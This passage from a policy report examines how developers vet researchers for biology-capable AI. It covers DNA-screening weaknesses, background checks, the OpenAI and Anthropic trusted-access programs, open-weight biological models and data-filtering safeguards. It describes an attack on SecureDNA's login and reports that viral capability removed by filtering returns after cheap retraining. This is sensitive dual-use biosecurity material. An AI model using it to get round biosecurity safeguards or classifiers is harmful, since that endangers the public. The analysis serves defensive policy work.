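Certificates also create technical weaknesses. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found that SecureDNA's custom login procedure worked in only one direction, so the hazard database and the servers that hold its encryption keys could not verify who was contacting them. An attacker who tricked an honest DNA maker into connecting to a malicious server could impersonate that company and bypass the limits on database searches. The team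 built a working demonstration, and version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the flaw.

Sherman and colleagues also found that the system did not bind exemption tokens and database responses tightly enough to each exchange. An attacker could have replayed or swapped the database's responses if a DNA maker reconnected within the same secure session, though the current software doesn't allow this. Exploiting either problem would not have required breaking the encryption.

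Even a flawless certificate would prove only that a biosafety officer had approved the customer. The officer could have been careless, or the customer could have lied. A buyer could also avoid SecureDNA by ordering from a company that doesn't screen, or by buying a synthesis machine for less than $50,000.

### Background checks for dangerous pathogens

The US government regulates possession of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that it believes could pose a severe threat. Laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program and accept inspections. Everyone who wants access to the agents must also pass an FBI security risk assessment, an electronic records check that is valid for three years.

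The check looks for "restricted persons", as defined in the U.S. Code. They include fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country unlawfully, and anyone convicted of or indicted for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The definition also covers people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, anyone dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and members of terrorist organisations.

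At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The program granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and denied access to 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one was denied for mental-health reasons. Four people appealed unsuccessfully.

No applicant was denied for links to terrorism, but that doesn't show whether the check works, because potential attackers may have stayed away or had clean records. The low denial rate is also a poor guide to what an AI developer should expect, since the applicants work at, or with, laboratories that have already registered.

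The law also bars nationals of countries that the US lists as state sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. None of the 2024 denials were on this ground either, perhaps because people who know about the bar don't apply. The list changes with foreign policy. The US removed Syria on 24 August 2026, leaving Iran, Cuba and North Korea (Watkins, 2026, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list after 47 years*). That day, this rule would have stopped barring a Syrian microbiologist on a US work visa, although nothing about the person had changed. Nationality is easy to check but is very weak evidence of an individual's intentions.

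Approving a workplace can take much longer than checking a person's records. One of the seven organisations the program newly registered in 2024 had applied in 2019. An AI developer could treat registration as good evidence of a safe workplace, but only 230 organisations were registered at the end of 2024, too few to require it of every applicant.

### Why most rejected applicants would be honest

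Attackers are presumably very rare among applicants, so even an accurate check will reject more honest people than attackers. Suppose a million people apply, ten of them malicious, and the check catches 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 1% of the rest. It would reject nine malicious applicants and about 10,000 honest ones. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

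The check stops nine of the ten attackers. It also rejects 1% of the 999,990 honest applicants, or about 10,000 people. Only about one in 1,100 rejected applicants is an attacker, so someone who is rejected is still almost certainly honest.

Stopping those nine people could still be worthwhile if any of them might have caused a pandemic. But the developer should not treat rejected applicants as suspects. Feldman and colleagues want developers to share a list of users who have lost access for misuse. If developers also added everyone who failed an entry check, almost everyone on the list would be honest.

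Now suppose the applicants' records are harder to confirm, perhaps because their university has no online staff directory or the checking service doesn't recognise their identity documents. The check still catches 90% of attackers but wrongly rejects 20% of honest applicants. Among a million applicants, again including ten attackers, it stops nine attackers and rejects about 200,000 honest researchers. That is about 22,000 honest people rejected for each attacker stopped, up from about 1,100.

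When error rates differ between groups, a small group can receive most of the wrongful rejections. If 900,000 honest applicants face the 1% error rate and 100,000 face the 20% rate, the check wrongly rejects 9,000 from the first group and 20,000 from the second. The second group is a tenth of the honest applicants but receives more than two-thirds of the wrongful rejections.

A second review by a human could correct many of these errors. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees recommended human judgement over purely automatic checks for this reason. At half an hour per case, one person working full time would take about two and a half years to review the 10,000 rejections in the first example, and about 50 years to review 200,000.

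Suppose the reviewers clear 90% of the honest applicants and mistakenly clear one of the nine attackers. In the first example, they still stop eight attackers, but 1,000 honest people remain shut out. In the group with poor records, 20,000 do. Review helps both groups, but people with poor records would still need better ways to prove who they are.

### Researchers without an institution to vouch for them

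Students usually belong to an institution but may have little other evidence that they are legitimate researchers. A university email address would satisfy the NTI framework's basic check, and a supervisor could confirm the student's project when a riskier tool requires more than that. The address may keep working after the student leaves, so developers need to repeat the check.

A startup may have experienced scientists and real funding but no biosafety committee or track record. It can also show the red flags listed in the DNA guidance for innocent reasons. Its founders may want orders delivered to a home address, or ask for unusual confidentiality because they have an invention to protect. Funding documents and a call with an investor would be fairer evidence than the company's age. Under "Know Your Scientist", a company's research division can vouch for its own staff, but only if the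 developer already trusts the company.

Independent researchers have the most difficulty proving they are legitimate. Feldman and colleagues argue that people outside institutions have little reason to use tools that can design pandemic agents, because most designs are useless without laboratory testing. This argument is reasonable for the riskiest design models but much weaker for a general model that restricts all of toxicology, since an independent scientist may only want to analyse published data.

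Feldman and colleagues propose that an institution can sponsor an outsider by submitting a request, vetting the person and the project, and taking responsibility for continuing oversight. They also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That is a poor inference, because the institution may lack the time, or the researcher may not know anyone there. The institution also has reason to refuse because all its staff could lose access.

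The NTI framework is more flexible because it counts membership of a relevant group as an affiliation and allows a reasonable explanation when someone lacks the usual scientific record. But an attacker can also write a reasonable explanation, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that these decisions ultimately depend on good-faith judgement. They also warn that common measures of legitimacy favour well-resourced, established institutions. In Wybitul's example, an independent researcher could get access to the middle category with an identity document but would still need a biosafety certificate for the highest.

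A developer could accept weaker proof of legitimacy at the start in return for closer supervision. It could limit an independent researcher to one project for a fixed period, keep the model on its own servers, and have someone review flagged results before releasing them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes a similar arrangement for sensitive data, with continuous monitoring and checks on what leaves the secure environment. The researcher would have less privacy and might wait longer for results, and the developer would have to pay reviewers.

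## What do the existing programs require, and what do they unlock?

OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted-access programs for biology that approve organisations rather than individual scientists. The organisation then decides which of its staff may use the model and is responsible for what they do with it. Feldman and colleagues proposed much the same arrangement, but the developers have written it as a commercial contract, so applying may involve more work for an organisation's lawyers than for its biosafety officer.

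OpenAI has three programs with overlapping purposes. Two cover its general models, and the third gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for the life sciences. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives access to Mythos, the less restricted version of its flagship model.

### OpenAI's special access program

The least formal of OpenAI's programs is for institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. An institution requests an application from its account representative, so a laboratory without a representative has nobody to ask. According to OpenAI's short help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company then considers the institution's governance, biosafety and security controls, and intended use of the models. The page sets no minimum standard for any of these.

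Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. The models still block anything associated with weaponisation or "other acute risks", OpenAI's usage policies still apply, and the company continues to monitor for abuse.

Approval therefore lets users get help with dual-use requests, while the model still refuses clearly harmful ones. A vetted virologist should get far fewer refusals but could still get some, because the filter will sometimes wrongly block advanced virology as weapons work. OpenAI gives no refusal rate for approved users, so it is hard to know how much easier approval makes their work.

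The help page describes a program that OpenAI is still building and refers to the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent. That program may well be an early stage of Trusted Access for Biology Research, which has a public application form and a much more detailed contract. Neither document mentions the other, so an institution with special access can't tell from them whether it also needs to apply for Trusted Access.

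### Trusted Access for Biology Research

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which is both the application form and the contract, offers approved organisations the company's mainline models for biological work. Organisations can apply even if they have never had an OpenAI account. The form directs anyone who needs the models most capable in biology to GPT-Rosalind.

OpenAI must be able to verify the applicant's identity and affiliation. The applicant must also have the authority to apply for the organisation and declare that it has given all the internal approvals it requires. At most universities, the head of a laboratory cannot sign such a contract alone, so the application has to go through a contracts office. How soon a scientist gets access will depend partly on that office.

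The research must be consistent with the organisation's mission. This is an easy way to check purpose, and it would catch requests for help with growing viruses from organisations whose work is unrelated to biology, such as a marketing agency. It does little to distinguish between projects at a large university, whose mission covers nearly all of biology.

Customers may use the program only for the activities described in their approved application. The contract's list of acceptable activities is broad:

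- biomedical research, clinical work and public health
- development of treatments, vaccines, diagnostics and other medical countermeasures
- genomics, computational biology and laboratory support
- biosafety and biosecurity
- regulatory and quality-assurance work
- scientific education under an institution's supervision
- life-sciences diligence, which usually means examining a company before investing in it

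OpenAI explicitly recognises supervised education as a use, so a university could seek access for teaching as well as research. It also recognises diligence, with the odd result that an investment firm assessing a biotechnology company has an accepted use, while an experienced virologist who works alone has no organisation to apply through. The virologist could set up a company, but would then have to promise internal controls that are hard for one person to maintain.

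#### The promises about insiders

An applicant must warrant by contract that it has several safeguards against insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse it. The organisation must have misconduct policies and a way to report misconduct, such as an anonymous channel. It must also have basic controls, such as periodic access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and separation of duties, so that no one person holds all the sensitive powers.

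The organisation must also name someone responsible for monitoring and responding to insider threats and actively overseeing use of the program. Affiliation checks miss malicious insiders. This requirement helps address that gap because colleagues are better placed than OpenAI to notice that someone's questions have nothing to do with their job.

A pharmaceutical company probably has most of these controls already. A university may have them in its computing department but not in its laboratories, where a professor often manages both the science and the accounts. A five-person startup would struggle to separate duties. The requirements are reasonable for an organisation handling dangerous capabilities, but they measure administrative capacity as much as trustworthiness.

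OpenAI relies heavily on applicants telling the truth, although it can demand further documents before approval and throughout the access period. Giving false or misleading information, or failing to tell OpenAI in writing when the information changes, is a material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to threaten the contract. The breach also applies to the customer's main agreement with OpenAI, so a careless biology application could put a company's other uses of the service at risk. This gives an established company a strong reason to be accurate, but it would matter much less to a front company set up only to get through the application.

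The duty to report changes also affects ordinary research. For example, a laboratory approved for work on influenza vaccines would have to update OpenAI before using the program for a new project on bacterial toxins. A laboratory that expects its interests to shift therefore has a reason to describe its work broadly at the start, which makes it harder to check later use against the description.

#### Incidents and liability

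Customers must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or compromise, and of any violation of the terms. Fast notice could let OpenAI suspend an account while an attacker is still using it. But the duty is so broad that it would cover not only a stolen password but also a student who used the program for a harmless project outside the approved application.

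The wording also leaves it somewhat unclear when the 24 hours begin. If a university discovers in June that two researchers shared a login in March, it can't report this within 24 hours of its happening. The period presumably starts when someone becomes suspicious, but a cautious customer would want OpenAI to confirm that.

The customer must also indemnify OpenAI. If someone uses the customer's access in violation of the terms and OpenAI owes a third party money as a result, the customer must cover that amount and reasonable legal fees. Suppose a researcher lends a login to a friend who uses it to cause harm, and the victims successfully sue OpenAI. The researcher's employer would have to pay, even if it knew nothing about the friend.

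The clause sets no upper limit and overrides any conflicting term in the customer's main contract. It exempts government bodies that cannot legally agree to such terms. This probably helps some public laboratories and universities, but private research institutes are not exempt.

An indemnity gives institutions a financial reason to supervise their staff, and it probably works best for modest, foreseeable losses. No university could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the clause would ruin the institution and still leave nearly all of the loss uncovered. For an honest applicant, the more likely effect is a delay while the institution's legal department decides whether to accept the clause.

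#### What the customer gets, and for how long

The document is much more specific about obligations than about what the models will do. OpenAI lists the activities it may approve, but not which subjects the models will discuss more freely or where they will still refuse. A virologist could persuade their university to accept all of these terms without knowing whether the model will answer the question it refused last week. The special access page suggests that it will answer questions about much dual-use work but not about anything close to weapons, though OpenAI may have set different boundaries for the two programs.

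The contract refers to an access period without giving its length. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, or make continued access depend on new requirements. It can also change the terms by posting a new version online. A customer accepts the changes by continuing to use the program, but they do not apply retroactively.

These powers let OpenAI act quickly when it suspects misuse, and a developer could hardly run a program like this without them. But the contract contains no appeal procedure and does not require OpenAI to give reasons. A laboratory that has built a two-year project around the model could lose access overnight because of a mistaken alert. The US program for dangerous pathogens at least lets people appeal a rejection.

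### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI restricts access to a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, as well as to sensitive answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes it as a model for biology, drug discovery and turning laboratory findings into treatments. It can help interpret a DNA sequence, plan an experiment or work through a long analysis using scientific databases.

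OpenAI launched the model in April 2026 as a research preview for qualified business customers in the United States. On 11 September it ended the preview and opened the program to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices taking effect on 5 October. Approved organisations can use the model in ChatGPT, through an API, or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also get later Rosalind models on release.

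OpenAI judges applicants on three principles: the organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit; have governance, compliance and misuse-prevention controls; and limit the model to approved users in a secure, well-managed environment. Under the first principle, a company studying an enzyme for an industrial process might pose no danger and still have to explain how the public benefits from its work.

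The first customers named in the announcement include the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit. OpenAI also names three large consulting firms that can help customers adopt the model. An organisation that can afford consultants probably won't find the governance requirements difficult. The September expansion opened access to organisations outside the US, but they still have to satisfy OpenAI that they are eligible.

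The benefit of approval to an organisation depends on how much better Rosalind is than the general models. In April, it outperformed GPT-5.4, a general model, on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, which tests research work such as searching the literature and designing protocols. The largest improvement was in designing the DNA and enzymes for a molecular cloning procedure.

OpenAI also tested Rosalind with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, using unpublished RNA sequences so that the model could not do well by remembering the answers. The model had to predict the function of some sequences and generate others. OpenAI compared it with 57 past scores from human experts and placed it above the 95th percentile for prediction and at about the 84th for generation. Those rankings use the best of the model's ten submissions, so they overstate its performance relative to the experts unless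 the experts also had ten attempts.

OpenAI's general models and Rosalind have both changed since April, so these figures no longer show what an organisation would lose by being refused access to Rosalind. If the general models have caught up with it, the decision on Trusted Access may matter more to most biologists.

OpenAI left one part of the launch open to anyone, the Life Sciences research plugin for Codex, which connects the general models to more than 50 databases and biology tools. A scientist without approval can therefore automate a literature review or a search for related sequences, as long as the general model's safeguards do not interrupt the work. OpenAI is treating the connections to public data as low-risk and the model's own biological reasoning as the part that needs vetting. This division is sensible because an attacker could already search the same databases by hand.

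### From Anthropic's exemptions to a verification program

Anthropic began by exempting some vetted customers whose legitimate work would have triggered the early, narrow classifiers it released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety policy at the time allowed trusted users to have a less guarded model only if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and keeping logs, gave equivalent assurance.

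Case-by-case exemptions can work while the classifiers affect few people, but they became much less practical once Fable 5's broader blocks affected almost every professional in the field.

Anthropic introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), published that month, Mythos 5.1 was available only through trusted-access programs, with safeguards meant to support cybersecurity and life-science work. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 in November.

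According to press accounts of the verification program, Anthropic authorises teams for a year of standard use and specific projects for six months of high-risk use. It monitors use after the fact and retains data for 30 days.

A team's authorisation can cover whatever standard work its members take on that year, so they don't need permission for each new idea. With a project authorisation, Anthropic can compare requests with a specific plan, and approval doesn't automatically give a scientist access for other dangerous subjects. SecureDNA's exemption tokens are similarly limited.

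A three-year high-risk project would need six consecutive authorisations, compared with three for standard work over the same period. Frequent renewal lets Anthropic catch changes in staff or purpose. But a late renewal could leave a laboratory without the model mid-experiment, unless access continues while the company decides.

Requiring a project for high-risk use is stricter than the NTI framework, which would accept a scientific reason for access to a hosted tool such as Mythos. But a general model that can help with many stages of a project may justify more caution than the specialised tools the framework mainly covers.

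#### Monitoring after the answer

Monitoring after the fact greatly helps researchers who run long automated tasks, which are especially vulnerable to false alarms. If reviewers check the records later, the task can finish, and the researcher may only have to answer a question about it.

The drawback of later review is that a harmful answer reaches the user before anyone examines it. Anthropic could then close the account and contact the institution or the authorities, but it could not take the information back. Later review therefore offers less protection than blocking does when someone needs only one answer. It works better against a long project, because warning signs might appear before the user has everything they need.

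If Anthropic deleted all records after thirty days, a reviewer investigating a six-month project at its end could read only about the last sixth of it. Reviewers would need longer records, or at least a lasting note of earlier alerts, to detect the gradual drift that concerns Feldman and colleagues.

Customers, by contrast, worry about their records being kept too long. A drug company's questions can reveal an unpublished compound or the weak point in a competitor's patent, and longer storage gives the records more time to leak. Anthropic's customers had already raised concerns about data retention, which the company listed alongside price and safeguards as feedback it had tried to address in Fable 5.1. Thirty days looks like a compromise between the needs of those customers and those of the people who have to investigate misuse.

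#### Which restrictions does each authorisation lift?

The press accounts are less clear about which models a high-risk authorisation covers. Anthropic's equivalent program for cybersecurity suggests one possibility. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers since October, depending on their work. Every tier gives access to the company's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, and to new models as they arrive, so the tiers most likely differ in how much the classifiers allow.

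If the biology program works the same way, a team with standard authorisation can use Mythos, and high-risk authorisation only adds more subjects. If high-risk authorisation is the only way to use the strongest model, many ordinary biologists would have to apply for it, and renew every six months, just to get better analysis. The first arrangement would be better for research and easier to justify, because the extra checks would apply only to dangerous work.

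It is also unclear whether approval for cybersecurity work gives access to biological capabilities. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a listing in a software directory, describes the model as lacking both Fable's cyber safeguards and its biology safeguards. According to the listing, organisations can get approval through either of the two verification programs, and business customers can also reach the model through Claude Security, an Anthropic product. Taken literally, this would mean that a company approved to look for software flaws could also ask unrestricted questions about virology without being vetted for biology work.

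That is probably a simplification by the directory. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as having safeguards suited to the two fields, rather than no safeguards, and its cyber program offers "reduced blocking classifiers". Anthropic could easily relax the cyber classifiers for a security firm and leave the biology ones in place. Still, a program that checks applicants' purposes has to grant permissions that match them, and outsiders will find that match harder to check when two very different groups are approved for the same model.

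#### Price is a separate obstacle

Verification doesn't seem to raise the model's price. TrustList gives Mythos 5.2 the same price as Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The extra burden on an institution is the staff time it spends applying, renewing and supervising.

Anthropic has also subsidised scientists' use of Claude. Its *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 one-year subscription places in August for researchers around the world. Standard places are free, and those with five times the usage limit cost $15 a month. The company also gives credits to selected research projects, until now mostly in biology, and is extending them to other sciences.

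A virologist with a subsidised Claude subscription would still need approval through a trusted-access program to use Mythos. Someone at an unrecognised institution could therefore receive a subsidy from the company but be unable to use the model for the relevant part of their work.

### The programs compared

The table gives the position in December 2026. The time limits for Anthropic's program come from press accounts.

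| Program | Who can apply | What approval opens | What the organisation must show or accept | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access | Selected institutions with a service agreement | More detailed dual-use answers, with weaponisation and other acute risks still blocked | Governance, biosafety and security controls, and a suitable use | Not stated |
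| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations, through a public form | Mainline models for the biology work in the approved application | Verifiable identity and authority, insider-risk controls, 24-hour incident notice, indemnity | Length not stated; OpenAI can end it at its discretion |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | Specialised life-science models, including new versions | Research with public benefit, good governance, secure access for approved users only | Not stated |
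| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations doing life-science work | Mythos, with safeguards adapted to the field | Successful application and verification; monitoring after use and 30-day data retention | One year per team for standard use; six months per project for high-risk use |

A university group that designs viruses to deliver gene therapies could, for example, describe its work to OpenAI's Trusted Access as developing treatments, which is on the approved list. The university would then have to accept the indemnity and name someone to oversee insider threats. With Anthropic, much would depend on whether the company classed the work as standard or high-risk. For high-risk work, the group would have to seek a new authorisation twice a year.

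The two companies could reach different decisions about the same group, because each sets its own criteria and neither accepts the other's approval as a credential. A group applying to both would have to explain its research twice and keep both descriptions up to date. A second application gives an honest group another chance after a mistaken refusal, but it also gives an attacker another chance.

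OpenAI's documents for its three programs contain no figures on applications, approvals, refusals or waiting times. Such figures would be useful even without details about the applicants, because written requirements don't show how hard it is to get approved. Under the same requirements, a program could approve nearly everyone within a week, which would be a minor inconvenience to researchers but would raise doubts about how closely anyone is checking. It could also take four months and refuse half of its applicants, which would be a serious obstacle. The US pathogen program publishes its approvals and denials, with reasons for the denials, and an AI developer could do the same without telling an attacker how to pass.

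## Can biological design models be kept to vetted users?

OpenAI and Anthropic can vet their users because people reach GPT-Rosalind and Mythos through services that the companies control. But universities build the large majority of biological design models, and many developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A laboratory that has published its weights has no accounts to close and no record of requests to review. It can't add a safeguard later, and nobody can recall the tool, as Zakaria notes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), so any vetting has to happen before the weights are public.

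The models are also small. Epoch AI's survey *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (February 2026) found that most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. A university group can train a model of that size without the huge data centres that leading chatbots need, so export restrictions on AI chips do little to control who builds one. AI agents may make it even easier to rebuild a restricted model. AISI tested this possibility by asking agents to recreate partly published models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists the creation of new tools among the uses of most concern.

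### How many are open, and how many have safeguards?

Researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compiled a Global Risk Index of about 1,100 AI tools for biology from 76 countries and assessed 57 leading tools in detail. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 of the 57 red, meaning high concern. Several of these could, for example, predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The researchers rated another 15 amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and saw no need for immediate action on the other 29.

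According to Chan and colleagues, 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component, and eight of the 13 rated dangerous (61.5%) were fully open. The index showed no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers were not generally holding back the more dangerous tools.

Epoch AI's survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including leading chatbots. About 23% have open weights, 58% have open code for running the model, and 3.8% are available only through an API. A group with the training code and data could train its own copy of a small model, so the share of models whose developers can't control who uses them is probably higher than 23%.

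Only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguard. Without the leading chatbots, the share falls to 1.4%, or about 17 models. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes an earlier Epoch AI count of more than 360 models, which put the share below 3%. There is little sign of improvement, although the two lists cover different kinds of model.

The eight fully open tools with a red rating are more worrying than the overall lack of safeguards, because many of these models design drug molecules or ordinary proteins and may not need any. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, a forum post, also points out that a catalogue can't show what a model would enable someone to do.

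Developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is dangerous. The academic paper *Protein Set Transformer* judges its own model of viral genomes to be low-risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. That judgment seems reasonable, but no rule required anyone else to check it. In July 2026 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced a policy against experiments that make biological agents more harmful. The NIH told The New York Times (2026) that the policy does not prohibit computer-based research "unless it involves an entity of concern". There is no agreed way to decide whether a virus that exists only as a model's output is such an entity.

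### Keeping the model behind an interface

A developer that hosts a model behind a website or an API can monitor its users and withdraw access, which is why the NTI framework has lighter checks for hosted tools. The developer can also set fixed limits for all users. Google DeepMind's web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to, does not accept certain viral proteins.

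Hosting a model makes it possible to vet users but is a poor fit for academic research. Running the model costs money, and users may want to retrain it on their own measurements, which most interfaces don't allow, or may not want to send unpublished drug designs to someone else's computer. Hosting also doesn't restrict access if the developer publishes the weights. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has a simple web interface, but anyone the institute barred from the website could download the model instead.

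### Sending the weights to approved users

AlphaFold 3 is the best-known example of a model whose developer releases weights on request. When Google DeepMind launched it in May 2024, it offered access only through a web server. In November 2024, the company published the code for running the model and began giving the weights to academics who applied, for non-commercial use only. The company decides each request at its own discretion, and recipients may not pass the weights on.

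Approved scientists can run the model privately and use it as much as their computers allow. But the developer can vet them only once and cannot see what they do afterward, and its contract with them helps only if someone discovers a breach. If one recipient leaks the weights, the model effectively becomes open-weight. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* suggests hiding identifiers in models and datasets so that officials can trace a leak to its source. Tracing a leak doesn't reverse it, however, and it is hard to make identifiers that survive editing.

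DeepMind's terms are also not mainly a biosecurity measure. They exclude a vaccine company with an excellent safety record because it is commercial, but don't require academics to show that their laboratories are safe. Restricting one model also achieves little if another group can build an equivalent. The same month DeepMind began sending out weights, a team at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model designed to match AlphaFold 3's accuracy, and allowed companies to use it.

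A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could give vetted users access first. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) proposes an embargo during which outside experts test a model and strengthen defences against it. For instance, DNA companies might update their screening software, or public-health laboratories might check that their diagnostic tests still work. The embargo would end when specified work was complete, because biological defences may not be ready after a fixed period such as 30 days.

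An embargo fits academic publishing more easily than permanent restriction does, and it would be most useful where a defence can be fixed quickly. It would offer much less protection against a model that could help design a more transmissible virus, because no one can prepare a vaccine for every possible design in a few months.

### Leaving dangerous data out of training

Some developers try to make the open version of a model safe for anyone to have. Evo 2's training data contains no genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. EvolutionaryScale, which developed the ESM3 protein model, removed viral data from the training data for ESM3's small open version, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. It did not release the weights of the largest version.

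The exclusions reduced Evo 2's performance on viruses. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025), Brixi, Durrant and colleagues compared the model's predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses, and found no correlation. When they tried to make it produce proteins from viruses that infect humans, the results were effectively random. But they had no version of Evo 2 trained on the missing viruses to compare it with, so they couldn't measure how much ability the exclusions had removed.

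Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, made that comparison with smaller protein models. They trained pairs of models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models in each pair differed only in whether their training data included viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, scoring 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the real effects. At the largest size, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average score across 31 sets of viral measurements by 0.124 and barely changed performance on other proteins.

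Unfiltered models became much better at ranking viral mutations as they got larger, but filtered models improved only 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, filtered models improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones. Filtering might therefore remove more viral capability from future models than from today's. However, most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. This was the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering had lowered the largest model's scores on this test.

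Further training also restored nearly all of the lost performance. With the largest model, this cost about $80 in computing time, though someone would still need suitable data and some skill in machine learning. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which retraining gave Evo 2 a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Brixi and colleagues had warned that further training might get around their precaution.

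Maiwald and colleagues tested prediction, not the design of working viruses, so their results don't show that $80 buys a model capable of designing a pandemic virus. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations in general, so the restored ability is limited. But if models improve and retraining stays this cheap, data exclusion will mostly stop people who use a model exactly as they downloaded it.

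Exclusion also takes the ability away from virologists, even thoroughly vetted ones. Maiwald and colleagues mention a possible solution, similar to the separate modules that Wybitul suggested. A developer would confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, and could then publish a version without that part and offer the complete one to trusted users. Other researchers have tried this on language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

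### Restricting the data: Biosecurity Data Levels

An attacker needs the missing data to restore a missing ability, and without it gains much less from open weights. Controlling the most dangerous data might therefore make it safer to publish models. This is part of the reasoning behind the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), which Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed in *Science* in February 2026. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by many of the same people, describes five levels.

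| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Examples | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | The vast majority of biological data | Open to anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Genetic sequences and protein structures | Managed access, with usage logs, download limits and alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics choose hosts, cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Measurements of which species a virus can infect | Accredited identity, with a physical security key |
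| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans transmissible, virulent, or resistant to immunity and medicines | Laboratory measurements of those properties | Approval for a particular use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families with human pandemic potential worse than known natural strains | Data on variants with demonstrated enhancements | Screening in advance, in a secure environment with further checks such as facial recognition |

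The names of the levels imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond. Every restricted category concerns viruses because the proposal focuses on pandemics. Data on the bacteria that cause plague or anthrax would therefore stay at BDL-0, and the levels would do little about biological weapons other than pandemic viruses.

The restrictions would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already on thousands of computers. This greatly weakens BDL-1, because large collections of viral sequences are already public. The upper levels are more promising because they mostly cover laboratory measurements of what a virus does, which take money and expertise to produce. An attacker who could make such measurements independently would already be unusually capable.

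The proposal assumes that models need this kind of measurement to learn dangerous abilities. It acknowledges that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if this approach became good enough. What a model learns from other organisms may also carry over to viruses. In the experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, the models that had seen no viral proteins still got somewhat better at ranking viral mutations as they got larger. Data controls would therefore probably make dangerous abilities harder to acquire, but not impossible.

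Under the proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board in the United States would write rules that bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it. They would be entitled to a decision by a deadline and an appeal before a neutral body, neither of which OpenAI's Trusted Access contract offers. The government would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Other countries with large research programs would need similar rules, because data published openly in one country is available everywhere.

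### Working on data that cannot leave

For the two highest levels, the proposal relies on trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where scientists can run their code on the data but can't take the data away. Health researchers already use them. OpenSAFELY lets approved researchers analyse patient records in England, and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative does the same in the United States.

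Suppose a vaccine group wants to train a model on new measurements of how a virus's mutations help it evade antibodies. The group and its institution would first sign an agreement limiting them to that project. The scientists would then send their code to an isolated computer with no incoming internet connection, which would record each job they ran. A reviewer would check all results for dangerous sequences or laboratory instructions before releasing them. A graph of the model's average accuracy would probably pass, but a list of the mutations most likely to defeat a vaccine might not.

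The trained model could also be dangerous, so the proposal would not let researchers export its weights if the training data was highly hazardous. Colleagues could use the model only inside the environment. It would then be a hosted model, with the same advantages for vetting and the same inconvenience for users.

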